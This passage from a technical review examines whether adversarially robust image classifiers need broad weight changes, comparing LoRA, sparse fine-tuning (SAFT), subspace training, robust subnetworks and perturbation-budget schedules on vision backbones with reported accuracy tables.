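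A more basic problem is that both halves of the comparison rely on random weights. In a pretrained network, the neurons' contributions may not cancel, and the large gradient may come from a few directions that a small change could remove.

### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analyse a case in which this happens. Their inputs are sparse combinations of d perpendicular patterns:

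x = Mz + noise

The columns M₁ to M_d of M are the patterns. Only about k of the d entries of z are nonzero, with k much smaller than √d, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of these entries. A two-layer ReLU network first learns from clean inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that it reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Ignoring constants, the weight vector of a typical successful neuron becomes:

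w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) · Σ over i ≠ j of w*ᵢMᵢ

The first term is a pure feature that detects one pattern. The rest, called a dense mixture, is a small amount of every other pattern, weighted by that pattern's effect w*ᵢ on the label. The weighted sum of all the patterns correlates slightly with the label on average, so gradient descent adds a little of it at every step. The mixture hardly responds to clean images, so removing it would hardly reduce the loss in clean training.

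Suppose d = 10,000 and k = 28, with all constants equal to 1. The mixture in each neuron has a length of 0.28. A clean image contains about 28 patterns with coefficients of around 0.19 and random signs, so the mixture contributes only about 0.003 to a neuron's input. An attacker who moves the image by 0.19 along the mixture changes each neuron's input by about 0.05. About 28 neurons are active, and their changes all push the output in the same direction, adding up to about 1.5. This reverses the label, because the clean output is only about 1. Without the mixtures, the same attack would change the output by about 0.05.

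Adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves the pure features mostly intact. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training from the clean-trained weights reaches nearly perfect robust accuracy against attacks of length up to slightly less than 1/√k. As d grows, the squared size of the weight change approaches zero relative to the squared size of the weights.

They also prove that no classifier linear in the corresponding tangent features at random initial weights can do meaningfully better than guessing under attack, even on data that a linear classifier could separate when clean. So in nearly the same setting, a network can become robust while staying close to its clean-trained weights, but not while staying close to its random start. This contrast is the strongest theoretical argument against applying the lazy-training results to pretrained backbones.

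### The size and rank of the correction

Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem limits the size of such a correction but does not address its rank. Their formula suggests that the rank is low, even though the correction changes every neuron, because the mixture is the same in each neuron except that it leaves out the neuron's own pattern. A low rank would put the correction within LoRA's reach.

In the example, if there is one neuron per pattern and every w*ᵢ is +1, the first layer's weight matrix has one singular value of about 29 and 9,999 others just below 1. A rank-one update can subtract the shared mixture from every neuron, leaving the pure features about 0.3% shorter. The update accounts for only about 7% of the matrix's squared size. By the Eckart–Young theorem, a low-rank update can correct this kind of sensitivity because nearly all of it is in one direction.

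Real mixtures may be less uniform. The theorem limits the size of the coefficients and their average, but they can still vary between neurons, and irregular variation would raise the rank of an exact correction. Allen-Zhu and Li also expect natural images to produce mixtures with more structure than their model has. The formula shows that a small, low-rank correction can be enough, but it doesn't establish this for ViT-B.

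Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support part of the theory. A ResNet-34 trained only on clean images had no robust accuracy. Adversarially training all its weights gave 46.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 when starting from the clean-trained weights and 45.7% when starting from random ones. Starting from non-robust features is therefore no handicap when every weight can change and the task stays the same.

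The weight changes in these networks were not especially small. Allen-Zhu and Li give 0.8 as a typical correlation between a neuron's weights before and after adversarial training, compared with at most about 0.2 between the trained weights and the random initial ones. A correlation of 0.8 still means the weight vector changed by at least 60% of its length. They stopped the adversarial stage once the network reached its target accuracy, because longer training could have changed individual neurons too much for this comparison.

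In the same experiment, they froze the early layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-34 and reset the later ones to random values. Training the later layers on clean images gave 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training of the same layers then restored robust accuracy to its original level, usually in fewer than 50 epochs. Robust frozen features are therefore not sufficient for robustness, but they did not prevent it here. The experiment did not include frozen layers from a standard network.

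### Pretrained weights are not random

How far weights move matters only relative to where they start, since a robust backbone needs no movement to be robust and a random network may stay fragile after any small movement. A standard backbone can become robust only if the allowed updates can reach a robust network. The purification result shows that they can for one kind of data, in a two-layer network whose task does not change. Adaptation normally changes the task, so the trainable parameters may have to build new features while removing the fragile parts of old ones.

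More recent theory describes in detail how networks learn features during training, often using inputs made up of separate patches. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites two 2025 analyses of adversarial training by Li and Li. One examines how networks learn robust features, and the other how memorising training examples lowers robust accuracy on new ones. This failure to generalise can occur whether or not any weights are frozen.

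Adversarial training can also discard a fragile feature instead of purifying it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proves that, in a simple model, training sets one weight to exactly zero once the perturbation budget passes a threshold, while another weight stays positive over the whole range of budgets considered. A linear classifier on a frozen backbone can also give a fragile feature zero weight, but this helps only if the remaining features carry enough information about the class.

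*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (2024) contrasts more directly with the lazy-training result. In a multi-index model, the correct output depends on only a few directions of the input. The paper shows that learning such a model to withstand attacks of limited Euclidean length can be as easy as learning it without an attacker. If clean pretraining has already found those directions, freezing them need not limit robust accuracy.

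## Whether robustness takes broader weight changes than clean accuracy

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model of feature purification, a small low-rank correction can make a clean-trained network robust. Explanations of why lightweight methods fall short often rest on the opposite assumption about real backbones, that robustness takes broader weight changes than clean accuracy does. This assumption is hard to test as stated, because "broad" can mean several things, and an update that is broad in one sense is often narrow in another.

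### Five measures of breadth

The breadth of an update can mean:

- the number of weights it changes
- its rank in each weight matrix
- the number of layers it reaches
- the distance it moves the weights, usually relative to their original size
- the dimension of the subspace that training searches, meaning the number of independent directions in which the weights as a whole can move

The table compares four ways of changing a 768 by 768 matrix, which has 589,824 entries. The number of trainable values is a rough measure of the subspace's dimension.

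| Change to the matrix | Entries changed | Highest possible rank | Trainable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 38 chosen entries in each row | 29,184 (4.9%) | 768 | 29,184 |
| LoRA of rank 19 | 589,824 (100%) | 19 | 29,184 |
| A trainable multiple of one fixed random matrix | 589,824 (100%) | 768 | 1 |

An update that changes only 5% of the entries in a 768 × 768 weight matrix can have full rank. Suppose it changes the diagonal entry of each row by 1 and 37 other entries in the row by 0.01. In every row, the change to the diagonal entry is larger than the other 37 changes combined, so the update is invertible and has rank 768. LoRA with the same number of trainable values cannot exceed rank 19. The positions of the changed entries also matter, because the same 29,184 entries packed into 38 complete rows would have a rank of at most 38. Rank does not determine how far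 an update moves the weights, since any of these updates can be tiny or enormous.

### Training a selected 5% of the weights

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that robustness needs few weights. They adversarially trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 and added up the absolute gradient of the adversarial loss for each weight. The top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total. The share was 61.9% on CIFAR-100, 63.6% on TinyImageNet and 43.2% for a ResNet-50.

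This concentration may not be specific to robustness, since the gradient of the clean loss could be just as concentrated. The size of a gradient also depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, dividing one layer's weights by 10 and multiplying the next layer's by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged but makes the first layer's gradients ten times as large.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the finished network depended on these weights. Setting the top 5% to zero cut robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% left it at 39.48%. Zeroing the top 5% also cut clean accuracy, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the weights matter for more than robustness. But robust accuracy fell by a larger proportion, which lowered the ratio of robust to clean accuracy from 51% to 12%.

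However, zeroing a weight removes its pretrained value as well as anything that fine-tuning added. The test therefore identifies weights that the finished network needs, which may not be the weights that had to change. Resetting weights to their pretrained values would better test which ones had to change.

The paper's method, sparse adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT), starts with one epoch of adversarial training to score each weight:

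sᵢ = average of | ∂L(x + δ, y; θ) / ∂θᵢ |

SAFT considers only the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward parts, trains the top-scoring 5% for 40 epochs, and freezes the rest. By the paper's count, it trains 3.1 million weights on ViT-B, or 3.6% of the network, compared with 4.7 million parameters for LoRA at rank 32. The choice of attack makes little difference to the scores, since the sets selected with four different attacks overlapped by 83% to 92%.

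The next table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network and dataset | LoRA | SAFT | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 38.63 (79.51) | 41.61 (82.55) | 41.16 (85.04) |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 34.97 (75.57) | 38.47 (78.13) | 40.53 (83.09) |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 29.85 (67.29) | 33.20 (67.37) | 35.92 (72.00) |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 19.76 (60.78) | 21.80 (62.60) | 22.58 (64.14) |
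| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 4.89 (55.53) | 14.34 (54.40) | 14.92 (58.82) |

SAFT was more robust than LoRA in every case. It slightly beat full fine-tuning on ViT-B and CIFAR-10, and came within a point of it on the other two datasets. Under AutoAttack, it fell short of full fine-tuning by 2.06 points on ViT-S and 2.72 on Swin-B, though Wang and colleagues describe the shortfall as about 1 point. SAFT's clean accuracy was always 1.5 to 5 points below that of full fine-tuning.

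Selecting even fewer weights worked nearly as well. With 1% of the weights selected on ViT-B, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.82%, 2.19 points higher than with LoRA, which had more than five times as many trainable parameters. Raising the share from 5% to 7% added only 0.07 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that SAFT can beat full fine-tuning because training fewer weights reduces overfitting. Their results on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same classes, fit this explanation. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 28.20% for SAFT, 27.10% for LoRA and 25.05% for full fine-tuning. LoRA had been about two points behind full fine-tuning on the original test set, so full fine-tuning lost more robustness than LoRA on the new images.

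### How strong the baselines were

SAFT's near-tie with full fine-tuning means less if full fine-tuning performed poorly. The baseline results in Yuan and colleagues' FullLoRA paper suggest that it did. Both groups used ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-1k, trained it on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs and attacked it with a budget of 8/255.

| Method | PGD-20, Wang and colleagues | PGD-20, Yuan and colleagues | AutoAttack, Wang and colleagues | AutoAttack, Yuan and colleagues |
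|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 43.60 | 52.85 | 41.16 | 48.26 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 41.58 | 49.96 | 38.63 | 45.13 |
| SAFT | 44.41 | – | 41.61 | – |

Under PGD-20, the robust accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' full fine-tuning was 9.25 points higher than SAFT's, and even their ordinary LoRA was well ahead of SAFT. A different balance between clean and robust accuracy cannot fully explain these gaps, because their LoRA also had higher clean accuracy (84.11% against SAFT's 82.55%).

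The learning rates may explain some of the difference. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 for full fine-tuning and 5 for LoRA, while Wang and colleagues report a single initial rate of 0.04. One rate is unlikely to suit methods that change the weights so differently. The two LoRA rates are not directly comparable, though, because LoRA implementations scale the correction BA differently.

This also casts doubt on LoRA's collapse on TinyImageNet. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the low-rank constraint, which they expect to do more harm the further the task is from the pretraining data. Yet Yuan and colleagues' LoRA, also at rank 32, reached 19.79% accuracy under PGD-20 on this dataset, compared with 6.71% for Wang and colleagues' LoRA. The comparison is not exact because Yuan and colleagues used larger images, but this rank evidently does not rule out a much better result.

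Wang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that SAFT falls behind when full fine-tuning reaches higher robust accuracy. With MART as the training loss, full fine-tuning reached 44.73% under AutoAttack, while SAFT reached 40.50%. With TRADES, the two were 0.34 points apart. SAFT's advantage over LoRA was more consistent and held with all three losses, though the doubt about LoRA's learning rate applies to each comparison.

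### Few parameters or low rank

SAFT outperforms LoRA with fewer trainable parameters, so LoRA's low rank is a more plausible cause of its weaker results than a lack of trainable parameters. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that the part of weight space relevant to robustness is "sparse rather than low-rank".

Wang and colleagues' results with DoRA support the case against low rank, but for a different reason than the one they give. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that also trains a separate length for each column of the weight matrix. On ViT-B and CIFAR-10, it scored 40.29% under AutoAttack, 1.66 points above LoRA and 1.32 below SAFT. They attribute the remaining gap to the low-rank part of DoRA's update. But rescaling the columns, like changing a layer norm's scales, can produce a full-rank change, and adding it closed more than half of the gap between LoRA and SAFT with only about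 0.1 million extra parameters.

However, this inference is uncertain because Wang and colleagues do not report a measured rank for SAFT's updates, which could be low. For a single input vector x, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of the gradient at the layer's output and x, so it has rank one. Its largest entries come from multiplying large entries of the output gradient by large entries of x. If the same few entries of x are large in most images, the selected weights will cluster in a few columns, and the rank of the update cannot exceed the number of those columns.

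LoRA and SAFT differ in more than rank. LoRA's 4.7 million parameters match the number needed to correct the query, key, value and feed-forward matrices, which would leave the attention output matrix frozen. SAFT could select weights from that matrix too. SAFT also chooses which weights to train based on an epoch of adversarial training, while LoRA's form is fixed in advance.

That information seems to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues trained 5% of ViT-B's weights on CIFAR-10 under four selection rules:

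| Rule for choosing the 5% | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.32 | 11.92 |
| Largest pretrained weights | 38.32 | 22.18 |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.33 | 25.36 |
| Largest gradients on attacked images (SAFT) | 82.55 | 44.41 |

A random 5% of the weights is spread over all rows and columns, so its update can have full rank. Its robust accuracy was still nearly 30 points lower than LoRA's, so a high possible rank is not enough. Of the weights selected by clean gradients, 31% are also selected by SAFT, yet training the clean-gradient selection gave robust accuracy 19 points lower than SAFT's. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the weights SAFT selects are specific to adversarial training.

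The controls may exaggerate this, because all four runs used the same training schedule. A random 5% of the weights receives about 5% of the total gradient, while SAFT's selection receives 67.7%. At the same learning rate, the random weights would initially move about 13 times less in total at each step. Their low clean accuracy is consistent with undertraining, and a higher learning rate might have narrowed the difference.

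SAFT also works without selecting exactly the right weights. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores during training, the overlap between the new top 5% and the original selection fell to about 56% by the tenth epoch and then stayed nearly constant. The fixed selection therefore missed almost half of the weights that later had the largest gradients.

These results are stronger evidence against low rank than against having few parameters, but they do not show that rank is LoRA's main problem. It may not be, since raising FullLoRA's rank beyond 32 gives only a very small gain.

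### Searching a small subspace

An update can change every weight and still be narrow in another sense. Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Subspace Adversarial Training*, restricted training to a few directions in the space of all weights. They first ran ordinary adversarial training on a ResNet-18, saving the weights twice per epoch, and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the weights had moved. They then returned to the start of the run and trained again, allowing movement only along those directions:

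w = w₀ + Pz

Here w₀ contains the starting weights, the columns of P are the chosen directions, and training changes only z. In adversarial training with a single-step attack on CIFAR-10, z had 80 entries, while the network had about 11 million weights.

The original single-step run reached at most 37.55% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and later fell to zero. Training in the 80-dimensional subspace reached 44.20% and stayed near that level. The subspace therefore contained networks more robust than any the original run had found. With a ten-step attack, training in a subspace reached 48.37%, compared with 47.29% for ordinary adversarial training.

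The small dimension is a misleading measure of what robustness takes, because the directions came from an adversarial run that trained every weight. P contains 80 numbers for each weight in the network, all of which depend on that run. The small dimension is also not specific to robustness, since earlier studies that the paper cites found that clean training works well in small subspaces too, including some chosen at random.

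### Robust subnetworks

A network can also become robust just by having some of its weights set to zero. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) started from a VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, which had 95.0% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. They trained an importance score for each weight on attacked images, then set the lower-scoring half of the weights to zero. With the other half unchanged, the network had 43.5% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 51.9% after adversarial training of the whole network.

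This is strong evidence against one version of the cap, because it shows that a standard network's weights can support considerable robustness at their original values if training can switch some of them off. But the search was not lightweight, since it trained one score per weight, and the resulting update changed half the network.

In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) found similar subnetworks in networks with random weights. They also trained a score for each weight on CIFAR-10 images attacked with seven-step PGD. In a ResNet-18, a subnetwork with 20% of the weights came within 2.08 points of the adversarially trained full network's robust accuracy and 2.43 points of its clean accuracy. In their main experiments, the random weights in each layer differed only in sign, so almost all the information about the task must have been in the choice of which weights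 to keep.

That choice of 20% of 11 million positions can encode about 8 million bits, the kind of hidden capacity that Kumar and colleagues identified in pruned networks. The choice also had to be fine-grained. When Fu and colleagues could remove only whole channels, they found no subnetwork with reasonable robustness.

### A switch with 768 values

The smallest change that separates a robust network from a non-robust one is in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022). They trained a ViT-B from scratch on clean and attacked ImageNet images together. The network used the same weights for both kinds of images, except for the classification token, a learned vector of 768 values that the network processes alongside the image patches. The final classifier in this version of ViT-B does not use the token's output, so the token affects the result only through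 attention.

With the clean token, the network had 83.56% clean accuracy and 0.01% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack at 4/255. Replacing that token with the adversarial one lowered clean accuracy to 77.69% and raised robust accuracy to 49.87%. Full adversarial training reached 56.19% robust accuracy. Using separate layer norms (38,000 parameters) increased robust accuracy only slightly, to 50.02%, and using separate patch embeddings (591,000 parameters) increased it to 50.69%.

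Changing 768 of 86 million values can therefore take a model from almost no robustness to most of what adversarial training achieves. But this worked because the shared weights had learned both behaviours during training. Yuan and colleagues trained only the layer norms of a standard backbone, which had no such training, and reached much lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The datasets, budgets and attacks differ, but the contrast suggests that what the frozen weights have learned matters more than how many values can change.

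### How few parameters clean accuracy needs

On clean data, very small updates can match full fine-tuning without a search for the right weights to update. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a standard ViT-B on clean images with seven methods, producing 231 models. Bias tuning, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning all reached about 90% clean accuracy on Caltech256 within 1,000 training steps, although bias tuning trained only 0.13% of the parameters.

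Higher rank doesn't seem to help clean accuracy either. *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification* (Ruan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested LoRA on 19 image tasks with 1,000 training images each. Average clean accuracy was 68.13% at rank 4 and 65.58% at rank 64.

Both studies also measured robustness after clean training. Ruan and colleagues found that LoRA's robust accuracy rose from 30.76% at rank 4 to 33.55% at rank 64, under a five-step attack with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255). With adapters, however, robust accuracy fell from 31.92% to 25.82% as the hidden size increased from 4 to 64. Linear probing lost less accuracy under attack than the other methods, so they call it more robust. But its clean accuracy was lower to begin with, and its robust accuracy was only 22.95%, compared with 32.03% for LoRA at rank 8.

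Li and colleagues measured clean and robust accuracy throughout training, using PGD attacks at 1/255. On Caltech256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10% while clean accuracy kept improving. They interpret this as the network first reusing pretrained features and later learning fragile ones from the new data.

They also scored each method by the area under its curve of best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. The table shows this area averaged over their five datasets. Compacter is a compressed adapter, and (IA)³ trains multipliers for a network's activations.

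| Method | Parameters trained | Average trade-off area |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.09 |
| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.15 |
| (IA)³ | 0.07% | 0.12 |
| Bias tuning | 0.13% | 0.17 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.12 |
| Adapters | 2.03% | 0.10 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 |

The adaptation method clearly affects robustness even when training is clean, but the effect does not follow the number of trainable parameters. Li and colleagues' toy model suggests that training more weights lets a classifier rely on a larger number of weaker signals, which would make it more fragile. The averages for bias tuning, LoRA and adapters fit this prediction, but linear probing does not, because it trains the fewest parameters and has the smallest area.

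The best method also varies with the task. Bias tuning was far ahead on CIFAR-10, with an area of 0.21 against 0.11 for full fine-tuning, but Compacter narrowly beat it on Caltech256. None of these runs trained the model to resist attacks, so they show how much fragility each method leaves or adds, but give little evidence of how much the weights must change to make a model robust.

### Which kind of breadth robustness needs

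Robustness and clean accuracy differ most clearly in how many layers need to change. On CIFAR-10, Hua and colleagues' linear probes on standard backbones had moderate clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy. Clean accuracy can come largely from the backbone's existing features, while robustness requires changes inside the backbone. Those changes probably need to reach early blocks too, because Chen and colleagues lost a lot of robustness when they froze them, although freezing also lowered clean accuracy.

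The evidence on rank is weaker. FullLoRA's robust accuracy rose with its rank, while Ruan and colleagues found no benefit from higher rank for clean accuracy. But FullLoRA's clean accuracy also rose, from 84.52% at rank 8 to 86.82% at rank 64. The higher rank may have made adversarial training easier in general, even if robustness doesn't require weight changes in more directions.

Robustness may require more information about which weights to change, rather than many more changed weights. Bias tuning matched full fine-tuning on clean images but was 19 points less robust in Hua and colleagues' adversarial runs on a standard ViT-B. SAFT's results show that changing only 1% of the weights can work much better when an adversarial search picks them, though the full fine-tuning baseline it matched was weak.

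Sehwag and colleagues' subnetwork search is a rare comparison that applies the same restriction to clean and robust accuracy. When they searched for clean accuracy, the best half of a clean-trained network scored 95.0% and the best half of an adversarially trained one scored 94.1%. When they searched for robust accuracy, the scores were 43.5% and 51.4%. The original weights changed clean accuracy by 0.9 points and robust accuracy by 7.9 points, so under a restricted update, robust accuracy depends much more than clean accuracy on what the network learned beforehand.

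There is no good evidence that robustness needs a higher-dimensional search than clean accuracy, since both robust and clean training have worked in small subspaces. It is also unclear whether the weights have to move farther for robustness. Purification theory is compatible with a relatively small movement, but the changes in Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet were not especially small, and nobody seems to have measured the minimum distance needed for either kind of accuracy. The best-supported version of the claim is therefore that robustness requires changes in more layers than clean accuracy does, a requirement that LoRA in every block already meets.

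## Training failures that look like limits of the features

LoRA in every block can change every layer it needs to, yet it sometimes ends with almost no robust accuracy when it starts from a standard backbone. The cause may be the way training begins rather than the frozen features. A standard network has no resistance to attacks, so attacking it at the full perturbation budget from the first epoch may prevent it from learning the new task at all. In that case, robust settings of the trainable parameters may exist, but training never gets near them. Full fine-tuning is the cleanest test of this explanation because every weight is trainable, so freezing cannot cause the failure.

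### Full fine-tuning at a fixed budget

Ngnawé and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned every weight of six standard backbones. Four were pretrained on labelled images (ViT-B, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50), and two were CLIP versions of ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B. The datasets were Caltech256 and four collections of similar-looking classes (200 bird species, 120 dog breeds, 196 car models and 100 aircraft variants). Each run lasted 50 epochs. The attack was APGD, a version of PGD with an adaptive step size, using seven steps in training and ten in testing.

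They first varied the budget for ViT-B and Swin-B. Even at 1/255, clean accuracy was up to 14% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255 it was at least 10% lower, and in the worst cases the network classified fewer than 5% of clean images correctly. They call this loss of clean accuracy suboptimal transfer.

The loss came with a delay in learning the task. Ordinary fine-tuning raised validation accuracy from the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, clean validation accuracy first passed 5% around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on the cars and after epoch 30 on the aircraft. Across runs, the correlation between the length of the delay and the severity of the loss was above 90%. Part of this correlation is built in, because a run that never passes 5% has both the longest possible delay and a very low final accuracy.

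When Swin-B was trained on the cars, its adversarial loss hardly fell in the first 20 epochs and stayed nearly equal to its clean loss. This fits the explanation already suggested for LoRA's collapse, that training settles on nearly the same uncertain answer for every image. A network that gives all 196 car models equal probability has a loss of ln 196, or 5.28, with or without an attack. A network that gives the right model a probability of 90% on clean images and 0.1% under attack has a clean loss of only 0.11 but an adversarial loss of 6.91. Adversarial training therefore favours the first network, even though it has learned nothing about cars, because its adversarial loss is lower.

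### Raising the budget gradually

The remedy that Ngnawé and colleagues propose is to change the budget during training. With ε as the target budget and t as the epoch, the training budget is:

ε(t) = 0, for t < T₁

ε(t) = ε · (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁), for T₁ ≤ t < T₂

ε(t) = ε, for t ≥ T₂

They set T₁ to 12 and T₂ to 37. For a target of 8/255, the network trains on clean images for 12 epochs. The budget then rises steadily, passing 3.2/255 at epoch 22 and 6.4/255 at epoch 32, and stays at 8/255 from epoch 37.

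The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five datasets, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Backbone | 4/255, fixed | 4/255, scheduled | 8/255, fixed | 8/255, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 16.89 (37.29) | 22.66 (70.96) | 5.84 (15.59) | 11.63 (63.91) |
| Swin-B | 32.08 (56.40) | 39.50 (79.78) | 14.21 (35.64) | 22.87 (72.55) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 37.59 (61.14) | 45.69 (84.05) | 9.61 (19.82) | 28.12 (79.04) |
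| ResNet-50 | 16.99 (37.26) | 20.13 (67.76) | 8.82 (22.88) | 10.48 (55.57) |
| CLIP ViT-B | 5.74 (12.73) | 39.14 (73.77) | 3.13 (8.59) | 24.94 (68.62) |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 14.38 (24.09) | 49.09 (80.74) | 7.41 (13.95) | 32.20 (76.40) |

The CLIP backbones gained the most from the schedule. On Caltech256 at 4/255, it raised CLIP ViT-B's clean accuracy from 31.91% to 74.83% and its robust accuracy from 15.49% to 46.64%. On the cars dataset, it raised CLIP ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy from 1.60% to 74.10%. AutoAttack, run only for Swin-B on the cars and aircraft datasets, lowered robust accuracy under the schedule by at most 1.2 points.

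Both versions used the learning rate and weight decay chosen for the fixed budget, so the schedule did not benefit from extra tuning. But the search may have chosen these values poorly. It was limited to 30 minutes per configuration and abandoned weak trials early, so it could have picked a poor learning rate if every trial stayed near chance for the first 25 epochs.

The shape of the schedule matters a great deal. These are the results for Swin-B on the cars with a target of 4/255:

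| Attacks begin (epoch) | Full budget reached (epoch) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.20 | 31.90 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.30 | 40.30 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.10 | 48.60 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.90 | 1.40 |
| 12 | 37 | 84.70 | 43.20 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.80 | 35.80 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the same network, data and trainable weights, robust accuracy ranged from 0.8% to 48.6%. The two networks that jumped to the full attack budget at epoch 12 or 25 lost what they had learned and never recovered. A sudden change in the budget can therefore be as damaging as a bad start. Late learning of the task cannot be the whole explanation, because these two networks had plenty of time to learn it before the attacks began.

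### Where the schedule did not help

At 4/255, robust accuracy fell with the schedule in nine of the 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, by as much as 5.3 points. In all nine, clean accuracy under the fixed budget had been at least 56%. The schedule raised robust accuracy in all 17 combinations where clean accuracy had been below 56%. One would expect this if the schedule mainly prevents failed runs and adds little to runs that were going well. At 8/255, robust accuracy fell in three combinations, although the count in the paper's text is two.

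Ngnawé and colleagues put more weight on expected robustness, their term for the average accuracy over all perturbation budgets from zero to the target. It rose in all 60 comparisons. But higher clean accuracy can raise this average even when robust accuracy at the target falls. For ConvNeXt-B on the dogs dataset at 4/255, expected robustness rose from 50.61% to 53.19% while robust accuracy fell from 31.61% to 26.31%. Expected robustness is therefore useful for choosing a model, but not for determining whether robust accuracy is capped at a particular budget.

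They also tried the schedule on robust backbones. The next table compares robust accuracy at 4/255 for three kinds of pretraining.

| Backbone | Aircraft, fixed | Aircraft, scheduled | Caltech256, fixed | Caltech256, scheduled | Cars, fixed | Cars, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, standard | 2.80 | 13.20 | 41.64 | 41.69 | 4.90 | 19.10 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 3.30 | 33.90 | 15.49 | 46.64 | 3.00 | 58.60 |
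| ViT-B, robust | 43.30 | 34.80 | 57.73 | 57.93 | 49.30 | 43.40 |
| ConvNeXt-B, standard | 4.50 | 38.00 | 61.54 | 61.45 | 43.20 | 57.70 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | 2.50 | 50.70 | 42.13 | 52.68 | 1.60 | 74.10 |
| ConvNeXt-B, robust | 62.00 | 49.70 | 67.11 | 66.89 | 68.40 | 63.90 |

Robust backbones did not need the schedule and usually lost robust accuracy with it, probably because 12 epochs on clean images overwrote some of their robust features. On the aircraft and Caltech256, they still outperformed every standard backbone of the same architecture. On the cars, both CLIP networks trained with the schedule outperformed them. This shows that a network can do very well on this task without robust pretraining, but it isn't a fair comparison of standard and robust pretraining because CLIP was pretrained on far more images.

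On the aircraft, the scheduled standard ConvNeXt-B was still 24 points behind the robust one, although every weight was trainable in both.

### What this means for frozen backbones

Hua and colleagues concluded that pretraining on a larger dataset could not replace robust pretraining, after CLIP ViT-B reached 5.29% robust accuracy when fully fine-tuned on Caltech256 at 8/255. In the newer experiments, which used the same data split, CLIP reached a similar 7.29% with a fixed budget but 33.70% with the schedule, higher than the 26.89% of the scheduled ImageNet ViT-B. CLIP's low accuracy in the earlier study was therefore largely a training failure, and the conclusion needs revising.

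LoRA's collapse on Caltech256 may also have been a training failure, since full fine-tuning can fail in the same way with nothing frozen. But LoRA might not recover under a schedule. Ngnawé and colleagues tested only full fine-tuning and leave LoRA to future work. As the attack budget rises, full fine-tuning can rebuild any feature that the attack breaks, but LoRA's small correction might lack the capacity to do so. A schedule can help training find robust weights only if LoRA can represent them.

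A bad starting point is least likely to explain failure in linear probing. For a fixed attacked image, the cross-entropy loss is convex in the linear classifier's weights, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The loss remains convex after taking the worst case over all attacks and averaging over images. With a strong enough attack and a suitable learning rate, training should therefore approach the lowest adversarial loss from any starting point. This makes the near-zero robust accuracy of linear probes on standard backbones much better evidence about the features than LoRA's collapse, although the classifier with the lowest loss need not have the highest robust accuracy.

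### A curriculum for LoRA

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a perturbation-budget schedule for LoRA, adapters or prompts. The closest experiment is in *DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025), which trained LoRA corrections on frozen CLIP models with attacks that grow stronger within a constant budget. Chopra and colleagues' GRACE method has a curriculum for LoRA, but it varies the rank of the weight perturbations rather than the image perturbation budget.

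The method measures how far each attack still is from its full strength. For an original image x⁰ and an altered image x, the score is:

c(x) = ε · ‖∇L(x)‖₁ − ⟨x − x⁰, ∇L(x)⟩

The score estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget. Suppose only one pixel value affects the loss, with a gradient of 3, and the budget is 0.03. The score is 0.09 before the attack, 0.03 after the attack moves the pixel by 0.02, and zero at the edge of the budget. During training, PGD stops as soon as the score falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.1 and declines steadily to zero, so attacks take only a few steps at first and more as training continues.

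The table compares this curriculum with ordinary PGD training for CLIP ViT-B/16 with four labelled images per class. It gives robust accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | LoRA with fixed-strength PGD | DAC-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 61.01 (82.60) | 72.86 (94.20) |
| DTD (textures) | 19.50 (37.59) | 31.44 (55.20) |
| Oxford Pets | 3.24 (4.80) | 44.45 (81.98) |
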